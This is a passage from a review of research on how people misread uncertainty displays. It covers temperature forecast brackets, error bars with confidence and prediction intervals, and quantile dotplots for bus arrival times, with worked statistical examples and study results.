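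A temperature range written in words still has to be correct. For almost two years, the text version published in the review gave the high as at least 44 °F and at most 38 °F, which is impossible. Joslyn and Savelli replaced it in their *Corrigendum* (2022) and explained that the mistake did not affect the conclusions.

The review also reports that the misreading harmed people's decisions, but that decisions were as good with the bracket as with the text, which is harder to reconcile with the 36%. Perhaps misreaders often made the right decision for the wrong reason. With a best forecast of 34 °F and an interval from 28 to 40 °F, a misreader expects a low of 28 °F and issues a freeze warning. Someone who reads the interval correctly and sees a one-in-three chance of freezing may well do the same. They would decide differently if a warning cost a lot and a missed freeze cost fairly little.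 A study that measured only decisions could therefore miss the error.

### Why people settle on a definite quantity

Joslyn and Savelli suggest that participants expected to see the day's high and low, because weather websites often show them together, and so took two numbers on the bracket for these. Once they had a reading that made sense, they had little reason to check the key. But if expectation were the only cause, drawing in the real daily change should have cleared up the confusion, and it did not.

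The researchers therefore suggest a more general cause. Keeping several possible temperatures and their probabilities in mind takes effort. People tend to replace a hard question with an easier one, which psychologists call attribute substitution, and "What will the temperature be?" is easier than "What might it be, and how likely is each value?" They do this quickly and without noticing. The substitution is often harmless because most decisions are about whether to act. A graphic may strengthen the habit by drawing attention before the key does and by making the forecast look concrete.

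Two of the researchers' own results fit this account poorly. In another experiment with the bracket, the experimenter read the key aloud to everyone at the start, and the error was no less common, so the problem can't just be that people skip the key. Working out 44 from 41 ± 3 also takes more effort than reading 41, which is hard to explain if people are trying to save effort. Joslyn and Savelli see this extra work as a sign of how strongly people are drawn to a definite forecast. They may be right, but if easy and laborious misreadings both count as mental shortcuts, it is hard to say what result would count against the theory.

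Whatever its cause, the error is also common with other forecast displays. The review describes a study in which professional weather forecasters saw a chart of the probability of more than 0.01 inch of rain. A third of them took a deeper red to mean more rain, not a greater chance of it. In another study, expert users from fields such as emergency management and agriculture explained a temperature outlook in their own words. Almost half said that a grey area meant normal temperatures, although it showed the probability of near-normal ones. Some may only have been speaking loosely.

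People can also make this error when a forecast uses only words. When German respondents saw a forecast with a 30% chance of rain, most chose an explanation that treated the probability as a definite amount of rain, either in 30% of the area or for 30% of the time.

### A question that can reveal the error

Studies can't detect this error if they tell participants that the forecast is uncertain. Even asking how likely the high is to exceed 44 °F reveals that 44 °F is not the predicted high. A question can detect the error only if the two readings lead to different answers and the wording doesn't reveal the correct one. Asking for the most likely high meets the first condition, because people who read the bracket correctly would answer 41 °F and people who misread it would answer 44 °F. It only partly meets the second, because "most likely" implies that other temperatures are possible, so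 the true share of misreaders may be higher than 36%. Asking which temperatures would be surprising is less useful, because both groups might be surprised by 48 °F.

Joslyn and Savelli recommend asking an open question about what the graphic means. This gives participants the fewest hints, but their answers are harder to score. In earlier research from the same laboratory, most people could not accurately explain a prediction interval, even though participants in other experiments used one well. A researcher looking for this error should therefore check whether an answer mentions more than one possible outcome, not whether it accurately defines the interval.

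### Remedies and the case for text

Practice seems to reduce this error. In the first of the experiments that led to the read-aloud test, participants made it less often after the first forecast. But they had also answered questions about that forecast, which may have taught them what the bracket meant, and people who glance at a weather website aren't asked such questions.

Forecasters can also add information that rules out a specific misreading. Fewer people misunderstood a 70% chance of rain when the forecast also gave the 30% chance of no rain. The longer version could still refer to shares of the area, but it makes both possible outcomes explicit. The temperature forecast could similarly add that there is a 10% chance of a high above 44 °F and a 10% chance of one below 38 °F, which might discourage people from treating the ends of the interval as limits. This approach is not reliable,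 however, since the line marking the real daily change targeted the misreading people were making and still failed to prevent it.

The review also collects suggestions for better graphics, but few have been tested in a way that could detect the error. One is to fade the ends of error bars, which closely resembles the blurred bar that didn't work. Another is to avoid emphasizing the median, which may distract from the uncertainty. In the temperature forecast, that would make the best estimate less prominent, and misreaders were already overlooking it. Animations that show one possible outcome after another look more promising because they have no fixed ends to mistake for a high and a low. Displays of many possible hurricane tracks also have no outline, and they reduced the error.

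The evidence favours text for a forecast of one number in one place, because text matched the graphics on understanding, trust and decision quality, and participants needed no training to use it. In *Communicating Weather Uncertainty*, Grounds (2016) had participants decide whether to salt roads and found that those with better number skills made better decisions, but that numerical uncertainty made no group's decisions substantially worse. It also doesn't seem to matter whether the text gives an 80% chance or says "8 out of 10 days". Grounds counts Savelli and Joslyn's work among the studies that found percentages and frequencies equally helpful for a decision about a single forecast.

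The advantage of text shrinks as the amount of information grows. A week of highs and lows would take 14 sentences, and no reasonable number of sentences can show how a risk varies across a region. Joslyn and Savelli accept that a map may then be the only option. Most of the direct evidence for text over brackets also comes from their laboratory and concerns temperature forecasts, which are unusually easy to misread. Few other forecasts include a familiar pair of numbers, like the daily high and low, that people could confuse with the ends of an interval.

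### The shape people imagine inside an interval

People who know that an interval shows uncertainty still have to guess how probability is spread inside it. In *Public Understanding of Visual Representations of Uncertainty in Temperature Forecasts* (2015), Tak, Toet and Van Erp showed people temperature ranges and asked how likely the temperature was to exceed a given value. The answers implied a distribution close to normal. The same researchers had found this in *The Perception of Visual Uncertainty Representation by Non-Experts* (2014), when 140 people judged where the boundary between two layers of earth might lie. Few of them can have had much experience of such boundaries, so they were probably applying a general assumption that the middle of a range is more likely than the ends.

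People who assume a roughly bell-shaped distribution can still misjudge probabilities. In the temperature study, the type of graphic affected people's estimates, especially for values outside the range. Their estimates also varied with the width of the range, even for values at the same relative position. If the distribution is normal, a temperature halfway between the centre and the upper end of an 80% interval has about a 26% chance of being exceeded, whatever the interval's width. In a related study, *Graphical uncertainty representations for ensemble predictions*, summary plots led people to substantially overestimate probabilities, while plots of many individual predictions produced the smallest overall bias.

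The percentage attached to an interval also changes the shape of the distribution people infer. Rinne and Mazzocco (2013), in *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, gave 194 psychology students the average annual rainfall of fictitious towns and an interval expressed in words. Each student saw a 60%, a 75%, a 90% and a 95% interval, all consistent with the same normal distribution. The students estimated the chance that next year's total would be within 3, 6 and 9 inches of the average. The researchers checked whether a normal, a more sharply peaked or a flat distribution best fitted each set of three answers.

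| Interval the students saw | Normal | More peaked | Flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (±5 inches) | 41% | 43% | 16% |
| 75% (±7 inches) | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| 90% (±10 inches) | 28% | 28% | 44% |
| 95% (±12 inches) | 20% | 32% | 48% |

Flat guesses were about three times as common with the 95% interval as with the 60% interval. Rinne and Mazzocco propose that people shrink the probability in proportion to the interval's width. The middle half of a 95% interval would then hold about 48% of the probability, whereas a normal distribution puts about 68% there. Students whose answers best fitted a flat shape did underestimate this probability by about 20 percentage points on average. Proportional shrinking causes a much smaller error close to the centre of the distribution, which is why narrower intervals led to better estimates.

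Each set had only three answers, so many of the fits were close and the classification of any one student is uncertain. The trend across the four intervals is much more certain. This trend may partly explain why the rainfall students often guessed flat shapes and the people in the Dutch researchers' graphical studies mostly did not, although the two groups also answered different kinds of question.

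The evidence on number skills is contradictory. In the temperature study, people with weaker skills tended to make flatter guesses. At the 95% level, a flat shape fitted the answers of 52% of the rainfall students who were best at maths and 35% of the weakest, but this difference could be due to chance.

An 80% interval lies between the two middle rows of the table, so a fair number of people would probably assume that all temperatures in Savelli and Joslyn's interval are equally likely, whether it is drawn as a bracket or written as a sentence. A 60% interval would give a better idea of the distribution's shape, but the temperature would fall outside it two days in five, and people who treat the ends as limits would think the forecast wrong much more often.

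Some people notice that they are guessing. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Communication in Time Series Predictions*, Karagappa, Kaur Betz and colleagues (2024) asked 31 people from health authorities, medicine and neuroscience how likely a predicted value was to fall within a certain range. The displays used overlapping bands, fading colour or shrinking circles to show more than two end points, but in about a third of cases participants said they lacked the information to make the estimate. Some wanted help converting an interval into a probability, and others wanted to know how accurate the model had been in the past, which an interval cannot show.

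## Error bars and the size of a treatment effect

Error bars are the thin lines that extend above and below a point or the top of a bar in charts of experimental results. Scientists often use them to show how precisely they have estimated an average, unlike the bracket around a temperature forecast, which describes a single future day. A reader who wants to know how much a treatment would help one person can easily mistake error bars for the range of individual results, and so think the treatment is far more reliable than it is.

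### Two correct intervals for the same trial

Suppose researchers give a treatment to 100 people and no treatment to another 100, then give everyone a test on which higher scores are better. The untreated group averages 100 and the treated group 106. Scores in both groups follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 15.

| | Untreated | Treated |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 100 | 106 |
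| 95% confidence interval for the average | 97.1 to 102.9 | 103.1 to 108.9 |
| 95% prediction interval for one person | 70.5 to 129.5 | 76.5 to 135.5 |

The confidence intervals extend 1.96 × 15/√100, or about 2.9 points, either side of each average and don't overlap, so the treatment looks decisive. The prediction intervals extend 1.96 × 15 × √(1 + 1/100), or about 29.5 points, and share 90% of their length, which makes the same treatment look almost useless.

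If one treated and one untreated person are chosen at random, the difference between their scores averages 6 points and has a standard deviation of 15√2, or about 21. The treated person therefore scores higher about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the treatment did nothing. Statisticians call this the probability of superiority. With 10,000 people in each group, the confidence intervals would shrink to 0.3 points either way and the gap between them would look very large, but the probability of superiority would still be 61%.

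The 61% is the chance that a random treated person outscores a random untreated one, not the share of people who benefit, as Dean Eckles (2023) explains in *Confusions about inference prediction and probability of superiority*. If the treatment adds six points to everyone's score, everyone benefits, but a random treated person still scores lower than a random untreated one 39% of the time because people differ to begin with. Most people can benefit even when the chance is below 50%. In an artificial example that Eckles takes from Hand (1992), three equally common types of patient score 5, 1 and 3 without treatment and 0, 2 and 4 with it. Two of the three types benefit, but a random treated patient outscores a random untreated one only a third of the time.

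### What people would pay for a better boulder

Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020), in *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects*, tested how the choice of interval affects laypeople's judgements of a treatment effect. Participants imagined competing against an equally skilled opponent to slide a boulder farther across ice and win 250 "Ice Dollars". They could rent a special boulder that slid 104 metres on average, compared with 100 metres for the ordinary one. The standard deviation was 15.3 metres for both boulders. The chart showed either confidence intervals of about ±1 metre or prediction intervals of about ±30 metres.

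The special boulder raised the chance of winning from 50% to 57%, so it was worth 17.5 Ice Dollars to anyone who cared only about expected winnings.

The researchers recruited 2,351 participants online for the first experiment and analysed the answers of the 1,743 who correctly said they would win half the time with the ordinary boulder. When the caption described only the interval in the chart, people who saw confidence intervals offered 80 Ice Dollars on average and put their chance of winning at 86%, compared with 50 Ice Dollars and 67% for people who saw prediction intervals. The groups differed by 0.57 standard deviations in their offers and by 1.29 in their estimated chance of winning.

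Both groups offered too much. The offer slider started at 250, which may have raised everyone's offers, but this can't explain the difference between the groups because it started there for both. The offers also roughly match what the rental would have been worth if people's beliefs had been correct. It would be worth 90 Ice Dollars with an 86% chance of winning and about 43 with a 67% chance. Most of the overpayment apparently came from misjudging the boulder rather than from making a poor choice given that judgement.

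Other participants saw the same charts with a caption that described both kinds of interval. The difference in estimated chances fell from 1.29 standard deviations to 0.40. The difference in offers fell less, from 30 Ice Dollars to 18 (72 against 54). This caption helped more than the key did in the temperature experiments, perhaps because it supplied numbers that were missing from the chart, whereas the key explained marks that people had already misread.

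Of the 2,400 people recruited for the second experiment, 1,830 remained after the same check. This experiment added a large effect, with a special boulder that averaged 116 metres and won 76% of the time. It also added an animation of individual slides and a display of the confidence intervals on an axis stretched to cover the range of individual slides, which made the intervals and the gap between them look small.

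For the small effect, average offers were 88 Ice Dollars with ordinary confidence intervals, 70 with the stretched axis, 52 with prediction intervals and 49 with the animation. Stretching the axis lowered people's offers but hardly changed their estimates of the chance of winning. The axis gave some idea of how much slide distances might vary, but the chart did not show how often each distance occurred.

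Participants then placed 100 virtual balls in 20 bins to show where they expected 100 slides of each boulder to land. Every group got the averages about right. For the small effect, people who had seen either version of the confidence intervals placed balls with a standard deviation of about 11 metres, and the others about 17.5 metres. The true standard deviation was 15.3 metres. The confidence intervals therefore led people to underestimate how much slides vary, but few can have read them as the range of individual slides, because that would imply a standard deviation of only about half a metre.

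Confidence intervals also made it harder to tell a large effect from a small one. The true chance of winning was 19 percentage points higher for the large effect than for the small one. Estimates rose by 10 points among people who saw prediction intervals or the animation, but by only 3 among those who saw confidence intervals. Many in the confidence interval group had already answered close to 100% for the small effect, so their estimates had little room to rise.

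### Showing one outcome at a time

The animation is a hypothetical outcome plot, a format that Hullman, Resnick and Adar (2015) introduced in *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots*. Each frame shows one random outcome from each group. Viewers estimate the probability of superiority by counting how often the treated outcome is higher, without needing to know what a standard deviation is.

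In one of that study's questions, 96 people saw the average amounts of two chemicals in vials of sea water, with error bars that covered 95% of the vials. They were asked how often a vial had more of chemical B than chemical A. The correct answer was about 75%, but over half gave an answer about 50 percentage points too low. People who saw the animation judged two or three quantities at once much more accurately. For a single quantity, the animation was mostly about as good as error bars.

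An animation can also show that outcomes vary together, which two separate intervals can't. If wind affects both competitors in a race, their results rise and fall together from frame to frame.

The main drawback is that viewers see only a sample. The boulder animation ran at 2.5 frames per second, so someone who watched for eight seconds saw 20 frames. If the better outcome has a 61% chance of winning, it should win in about 12 of them, but anything from 8 to 16 would not be unusual.

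In the boulder experiment, the animation was no better than prediction intervals. Hofman and colleagues suspect this was because of their questions. Participants first said that they would win half the time with the ordinary boulder, which made it obvious that the answer for the special one had to be higher. More people got the direction wrong in the sea-water study, and the animation may have done better there partly because it prevented this error.

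*Hypothetical Outcome Plots Help Untrained Observers Judge Trends in Ambiguous Data* (Kale, Nguyen and colleagues, 2018) used a task closer to reading the news, in which participants decided which of two underlying trends had produced a set of figures. They could decide correctly from weaker evidence when they had animations to refer to than when they had error bars or many possible lines drawn at once.

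### Distance as a shortcut

*Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (Kale, Kay and Hullman, 2020) compared four chart formats (95% intervals for outcomes, animations, density plots and quantile dotplots), each with and without a vertical line at the average. The 622 participants managed an imaginary sports team and saw the points it might score with and without a new player. For each of 32 charts, they estimated how often the team would score more with the player (the probability of superiority) and decided whether to pay $1 million for a better chance at an award worth $3.17 million. The chance of winning the award without the player was 50%, so paying was worthwhile only if the player raised it above about 82%, which corresponds to a probability of superiority of 74%.

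The researchers also asked people how they had used the charts, and 442 gave informative answers. The table combines their answers with the average error in estimates for charts without a line at the average.

| Format | Average error (percentage points) | Readers who used distance and did not mention spread |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 14.8 | 65% |
| Animations | 14.0 | 64% |
| Density plots | 12.4 | 62% |
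| Quantile dotplots | 8.6 | 58% |

Most people looked at how far apart the two distributions were. Only 8% said they had judged that distance relative to the spread. A common measure of effect size, Cohen's d, is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation. Readers can see the difference at a glance, but taking account of the spread requires a second judgement and then a comparison. Looking only at distance works as long as every chart has the same spread and the same axis. But if the standard deviation in the test-score example were 5 instead of 15, the probability of superiority for the same six-point gap would be 80% instead of 61%.

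The answers also help explain why the animations did no better than intervals. Only 19 of 121 people who saw animations said they counted how often the two outcomes changed order, the strategy the format is designed for. However, people could report only the strategies they noticed and could put into words, and 29% of people switched between strategies.

Adding a line at the average changed little. It raised the average error in estimates by less than a percentage point when the distributions were narrow. When they were wide, it lowered the error by 1 to 1.5 points for density plots and intervals.

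The spread had a much larger effect on decisions. All the charts used the same axis, and the wide distributions had three times the standard deviation of the narrow ones, so for the same effect size, the averages of the wide distributions were three times as far apart. Without the lines, people who saw wide distributions were as likely as not to buy a player who raised the chance of winning to only about 72%, 10 points below the level that justified the price. The lines increased this bias by about 2 points on average, but the change was reliable only for intervals.

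Kale and colleagues suggest that the lines mattered so little because most people were using distance anyway. Of the 67 people who started with the lines and relied on them, 44 still tried to locate the averages by eye once the lines were gone.

Quantile dotplots gave the best estimates, but density plots without lines were the safest choice for decisions across both levels of spread. One possible reason is that people judge the same information differently for different purposes. Participants may also have taken less care over their estimates, since only their decisions earned a bonus.

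These participants tended to underestimate effects, while the boulder participants overestimated the small one. The axes probably explain much of this difference. The boulder chart with confidence intervals covered only a few metres, so a 4-metre gap filled most of it. The sports charts needed room for the widest distributions, so even a large effect could look small. But the axes can't explain all of the difference, because people also overestimated the small boulder effect from prediction intervals, where the gap looked tiny.

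### Values inside and outside the bar

Many charts draw the average as the top of a solid bar, which creates another problem. Newman and Scholl (2012) found that people think values inside the bar are more likely than values outside it that are equally far from the average, which is called the within-the-bar bias. If the bar rises to 106, a score of 96 seems more likely than a score of 116, although the two are equally likely in a symmetric distribution. The boulder charts used dots instead of bars to avoid this bias.

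In *Error Bars Considered Harmful*, Correll and Gleicher (2014) compared bars and error bars with alternatives such as a modified box plot and a gradient plot, which fades with distance from the average. In their slides, they objected that error bars are ambiguous, asymmetric and "all or nothing". People should be less confident in their judgements about averages when the margin of error is larger, but Correll and Gleicher reported in a 2013 summary that viewers of error bars failed to make even this basic adjustment. With other formats, people made decisions that took better account of the margin of error.

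More recent work suggests that the average bias may combine two groups, people who read the bar correctly and people who misunderstand it completely. Wilmer and Kerns (2025), in *The Uniformity Fallacy*, asked people to copy bar charts from psychology textbooks and draw 20 dots for the values behind each bar. Of the 520 drawings they analysed, by 134 people, 27% had at least 80% of the dots inside the bar, as if its tip marked the limit of the data. In an earlier study by the same researchers, about one person in five made this mistake, and most of the others placed the dots evenly around the tip.

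On this account, the within-the-bar bias is a serious error made by a minority of readers, not a slight bias in everyone. Reimann (2024) challenges this account in *Perception of means in bar charts*, with a study that found the bias but not the error.

A second problem, which gave the paper its title, was that in 35% of the drawings the dots were spread at least as evenly as in a flat distribution, with no thinning towards the ends. This error was almost unrelated to education or statistics courses, and people who were more confident in their dots tended to draw flatter distributions.

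Some of this flatness may arise because people drawing by hand space out their dots to keep them legible. The boulder participants, who stacked virtual balls in bins, mostly produced bell shapes. But about half of them had seen how much individual slides varied, in prediction intervals or the animation, which may also explain part of the difference.

### Experts misread error bars too

Error bars can show different quantities. Hofman and colleagues cite a review of articles published in the journal *Nature Methods* in 2012, in which 49% of error bars showed the standard error (the uncertainty in the average), 42% showed the standard deviation, and 5% had no explanation. In the test-score example, an error bar would extend 1.5 points if it showed one standard error and 15 points if it showed one standard deviation, so a reader who confused the two would be wrong by a factor of ten.

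Researchers also make mistakes when they know what the bars represent. Belia and colleagues (2005) asked researchers in psychology, neuroscience and medicine to position error bars on a chart. According to Hofman and colleagues, most did not understand how overlap relates to statistical significance or why the study's design matters. In a similar 2014 study, researchers and graduate students endorsed, on average, more than half of a set of false statements about confidence intervals.

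If the confidence intervals of two independent groups don't overlap, the difference between the groups is significant. But the difference can also be significant when the intervals overlap, contrary to a common rule. If the treated group in the example had averaged 105, its interval would have started at 102.1 and overlapped with the untreated group's, which ends at 102.9. The standard error of the difference is √(1.5² + 1.5²), or about 2.1 points, so a five-point difference is still significant at the 5% level. Checking for overlap is even less useful when the same people take the test before and after treatment, because the precision of the change depends on how closely each person's two scores are related, which the separate intervals don't show.

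Researchers have many opportunities to make this mistake. *Decoupling visualization and testing when presenting confidence intervals* (2025) reports that 57% of the research articles in one 2024 volume of *The American Political Science Review* used graphs that showed estimates with confidence bounds.

Experts also take a precise average to mean that individual outcomes are predictable, as the boulder participants did. *An illusion of predictability in scientific results* (Zhang, Heck and colleagues, 2023) reports three experiments with medical professionals, data scientists and university faculty. Participants who saw only the uncertainty in the averages overestimated treatment effects. Those who also saw how much individuals varied judged the effects more accurately, and on average their other impressions of the results did not change.

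### When to show a confidence interval

A confidence interval is the right thing to show when the decision depends on an average. A health service that plans to treat 10,000 people can expect most of the variation between them to cancel out, so it needs to know whether the average gain is closer to two points or ten. A prediction interval for one patient would make a worthwhile programme look pointless.

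Confidence intervals also show whether a study has established any effect. If the trial had tested only 25 people per group and found the same averages and standard deviation, its prediction intervals would widen from 29.5 to about 30 points either way, which few readers would notice. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −2 to 14 points, so the treatment might do nothing or even do some harm.

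This matters for one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a study of violent video games and aggression. Eckles points out that the original difference was barely significant, appeared only in some trials of the task, and was in the length of noise blasts but not their loudness. With so little evidence that an effect exists, its size for individuals is a secondary question.

For comparing two groups, a single interval for the difference is usually better than one for each group, because readers don't have to judge whether two intervals overlap. In the original trial, the interval for the difference runs from about 1.8 to 10.2 points, so it excludes zero. However, it doesn't show how much individuals vary, and the boulder experiments did not test how laypeople read it.

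Even someone deciding for themselves may not need to know how much individuals vary. If a treatment adds six points to everyone's score and six points are worth the price, a wide spread in other people's scores doesn't matter. The boulder contest was different because only beating the opponent counted. A head teacher who announces a new programme and wants to know whether the school will visibly outperform its neighbours is in a similar position to the contestants. Hullman, who co-wrote the boulder study, agreed in a reply to Eckles that how much variance matters depends on the decision and its stakes.

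Showing variation matters more when readers might draw conclusions about the members of a group. In one experiment in *Dispersion vs Disparity* (2022), participants saw charts of social outcomes for different groups. When the charts showed only averages, participants agreed more strongly with explanations that attributed the differences to the people in those groups than when the charts included prediction intervals.

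When both questions matter, the results from Zhang and colleagues support showing both kinds of uncertainty, for example by plotting individual data points alongside the average and its confidence interval. But Hofman and colleagues note that an axis long enough for individual outcomes can make a small difference between averages hard to see, and that drawing two charts for every result would burden authors and readers. Eckles adds that plotting every point makes little sense with 100,000 observations or more.

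## Bus arrival times as density plots, dots and text

Bus riders need to know how much a single arrival time can vary. They also make the same decision repeatedly and soon learn how it turned out. Researchers have therefore used bus arrivals to test how well people read probabilities from density plots and dots, and whether their decisions improve with practice.

### When to be at the stop

Kay, Kola and colleagues (2016), in *When (ish) is My Bus?*, surveyed 172 users of OneBusAway, a phone app that predicts bus arrivals. One of the most common questions they used it to answer was when to start walking to the stop. A common bad experience was to see a delay in the app, stay at home a little longer, and miss the bus because it had made up the time.

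The best time to reach the stop depends on how much a rider loses by waiting or by missing the bus. Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) expressed these losses in coins in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*. In one of their scenarios, a rider is watching television before meeting friends for brunch. The rider earns 8 coins for each minute of television and 14 for each minute of brunch, and loses 14 for each minute at the stop.

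Suppose the bus's arrival time has a normal distribution with a mean of 10 minutes from now and a standard deviation of 3, and that the next bus always comes 30 minutes after the first. Going to the stop a minute later gains 22 coins, 8 from television and 14 from waiting less. Missing the bus costs 840 coins, because the rider spends 30 more minutes at the stop and 30 fewer at brunch. If brunch lasts up to 90 minutes, the average payoff for reaching the stop at minute *a* is

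1,120 + 22*a* − 840 × (chance that the bus comes before *a*).

| Time at the stop | Chance of missing the bus | Average payoff (coins) | Share of the best payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | under 0.1% | 1,120 | 94% |
| Minute 3 | 1% | 1,178 | 99% |
| Minute 5 | 5% | 1,190 | 100% |
| Minute 7 | 16% | 1,141 | 96% |
| Minute 9 | 37% | 1,008 | 85% |
| Minute 10 | 50% | 920 | 77% |

A rider who trusts the predicted time and arrives at minute 10 misses half the buses. The best whole minute to arrive is 5, but nobody could work that out from a display that shows only "10 min". The best minute also depends on the costs. If the next bus came after seven and a half minutes instead of 30, missing the first would cost 210 coins, and the best choice would be minute 8, with a 25% chance of missing the first bus.

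### From an area to a count

A density plot shows the roughly 16% chance that the bus comes before minute 7 as an area under the curve. The reader has to pick out a slice with a curved edge and judge what fraction of the whole shape it fills.

Density plots are also hard to fit on small screens. If one bus's arrival time has half the standard deviation of another's, its curve must be twice as tall to cover the same area. An app that lists ten buses has little height for each, so designers may squash the tall curves. The same area then stands for different probabilities in different rows. Kay and colleagues limited this problem by squashing only the curves that were too tall for their row.

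Their alternative was the quantile dotplot. To draw one with 20 dots, the designer divides the distribution into 20 parts, each with a 5% probability, and puts a dot at the middle of each part. The dots therefore mark the times by which the bus has a 2.5%, 7.5%, 12.5% and so on up to a 97.5% chance of having arrived. In the example, the first four times are 4.1, 5.7, 6.5 and 7.2 minutes, and the last is 15.9. The designer then stacks neighbouring dots in columns. With columns two minutes wide, starting at minute 3, the stacks are 1, 2, 4, 6, 4, 2 and 1 dots high, roughly the same bell shape as the density plot.

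Three of the 20 dots are to the left of minute 7, so a reader who counts them gets 15%, close to the true 16%. A rider willing to miss one bus in 20 can choose a time with one dot to its left, such as minute 5, the best choice in the brunch example. Because the dots are evenly spaced quantiles, the same distribution always produces the same plot, whereas 20 random draws would produce a different one each time.

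### How precisely riders read the dots

Kay and colleagues tested the format on 541 people, 90% of whom already used OneBusAway. Each person saw four displays: a density plot, a dotplot with 20 dots, a dotplot with 100 dots, and a "stripeplot" of 50 thin lines that are closer together where arrival is more likely. Participants used a slider to answer questions such as how likely the bus was to arrive within 10 minutes.

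| Display | Standard deviation of estimates when the true chance is 50% (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Dotplot, 20 dots | 11 |
| Dotplot, 100 dots | 13 |
| Density plot | 13 |
| Stripeplot, 50 lines | 16 |

Estimates from the density plot varied about 1.15 times as much as those from 20 dots, with a 95% credible interval of 1.04 to 1.26. The gain from the dots was small, at one to three percentage points. On average, people slightly overestimated the probabilities with every display. The researchers considered variation more important than this bias, because a rider can learn to correct a consistent error.

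The 100-dot version lost the advantage, probably because few people will count that many dots. The columns in a 20-dot plot are rarely more than five dots high, and people can tell how many objects there are without counting, up to about five. *Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow* (2025), a guide for statisticians, repeats the finding about 100 dots but still prefers dotplots in many cases, partly because readers can quickly estimate probabilities in the tails.

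People were also more confident with 20 dots, at 81 out of 100 compared with 73 for the next highest display. This was the only display where more confident answers tended to be more accurate, and the correlation was weak (−0.18 between confidence and error). People rated the density plot much higher for visual appeal, at 66 out of 100 compared with 43 for the 20 dots.

### Forty buses with ten displays

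The sports-team experiment showed that more precise estimates don't guarantee better decisions. Fernandes and colleagues tested decisions about buses directly, analysing data from 408 online workers who each used one display and one scenario for up to 40 buses.

The other two scenarios used different payoffs. In the festival scenario, each minute at the festival or at home afterwards earned 14 coins, and each minute at the stop cost 14. In the museum scenario, each minute at the museum earned 8 coins, each minute at home afterwards earned 17, and each minute at the stop cost 17. The researchers based these values on a survey of ten regular riders. Participants who earned more coins received a larger bonus.

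The control group saw only the most probable arrival time. Three groups read text that added one probability, at a level of 60%, 85% or 99%. *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* quotes an example of the 85% version: "Very good chance [∼85%] of arriving 7 min from now or later". The other six groups saw one of these graphics:

- a plot of the 50% and 95% prediction intervals
- a density plot
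- a density plot with the middle 50% marked
- a dotplot with 20 dots
- a dotplot with 50 dots
- a cumulative plot, whose height at each minute gives the chance that the bus has not yet come

Most people are unfamiliar with the cumulative plot, but it doesn't require them to judge areas. For the bus in the example, a reader only has to read off the curve's height at minute 7, which is 84%.

After each choice, participants learned when the bus had come and how many coins they had won or lost. The researchers scored each choice by its average payoff over all possible arrival times, as a share of the best possible average (the last column of the brunch table).

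By the final bus, decisions made with the 50-dot plot earned 97% of the best possible payoff on average, 5 percentage points more than those made with the single time (95% interval 2 to 8 points). The cumulative plot did nearly as well. The 20-dot plot and the 99% text both averaged about 95%, with the 60% text just below. Density and interval plots ranked lower, and the 85% text was no better than the single time.

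The best displays also made decisions more consistent. With 50 dots, the standard deviation of the scores was about 3 percentage points on the final bus, 4 points less than with the single time. The 20-dot plot and the 99% text produced the same average score, but scores varied more with the text, so the least successful text users probably did worse.

### What practice added

With the best displays, decisions improved by an average of about 5 percentage points over the 40 buses, and their standard deviation fell by about 4 points. In pilot tests, people did most of their learning in the first 30 decisions. People who saw the single time or the 85% text improved very little, although they received the same feedback.

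One possible reason is that a display of the whole distribution lets people learn a rule that works for many forecasts. After several buses, a participant with a dotplot might learn to choose the latest whole minute with one dot to its left. Someone who sees a single time can only learn a rule like "go five minutes early". In the brunch example, both rules give minute 5. But for a bus with a mean of 20 minutes and a standard deviation of 5, the dot rule gives minute 12, which earns almost exactly as much as the best choice, while going five minutes early costs about 21 coins on average.

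The experiment can't confirm that participants used such rules, but it suggests that feedback helps most when people can connect the outcome to something they saw in the forecast.

### Why some text did as well as the graphics

A sentence with one probability is enough when that probability is close to the risk the rider should accept. In the brunch example, the 99% text would give minute 3, the 85% text minute 7 and the 60% text minute 9. A rider who went to the stop at the stated time would earn 99%, 96% and 85% of the best payoff, respectively. This fits the good results with the 99% text and the weaker ones with the 85% text.

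The 60% text wasn't the worst of the three, though by this reasoning it should have been. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that 60% sounded risky enough to make people leave extra time. People may also have treated 85% and 99% as roughly the same "high chance", which would have made them overconfident with the 85% text.

Neither of the successful levels would be best for every trip. If the next bus came after seven and a half minutes, going at minute 7 would cost about 2 coins more than the best choice, and going at minute 3 about 59 more. A company could choose a good percentage for its text if all its riders had similar costs. Otherwise it would have to publish several percentages or show the whole distribution.

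### A reanalysis with a different ranking

High scores are easy to earn in the brunch table, so 97% is less impressive than it sounds. A rider who goes to the stop immediately, without looking at the forecast, earns 94% of the best payoff, because most of the coins come from 90 minutes of brunch.

Wu, Guo and colleagues, including Jessica Hullman, who also co-wrote the original study, calculated this baseline for the experiment itself in *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (2023). Someone who chose the best fixed time and used it for every bus would earn 92%, 90% or 96% of the best payoff, depending on the scenario. The control group's final score of about 92% was therefore roughly what people could have earned by ignoring the app. The 50-dot plot's 5-point lead is more impressive than it looks, because only about 4 to 10 points were available above the baseline.

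The participants had little reason to try for those points. Across all 40 buses, using the forecast perfectly instead of choosing the best fixed time would have raised their pay by between 4 and just under 30 cents. Wu and colleagues recommend subtracting a fixed number of coins from every score before converting it to money, so that more of the pay depends on using the display.

They also ranked the displays in each scenario by average score over all 40 decisions. The 60% text came first for brunch and the festival, and the 85% text for the museum. The 50-dot plot came fourth for brunch and the festival, and eighth for the museum.

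This contradicts the original ranking. The original study compared the displays on the final bus, but that doesn't fully explain the difference, because Fernandes and colleagues had reported that the 50-dot plot was ahead from the start. Wu and colleagues simulated scores from their own statistical model of people's choices, and they could not exactly reproduce the original payoffs. The sample was also small for comparing ten displays in three scenarios, with about 14 people per combination if the groups were equal in size.

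The experiment gives reasonable evidence that showing uncertainty can help, but it doesn't establish that dots lead to better decisions than a well-chosen sentence. In the festival scenario, the reanalysis found that showing a single arrival time conveyed 47% of the information useful for the decision, while every other display conveyed over 65%.

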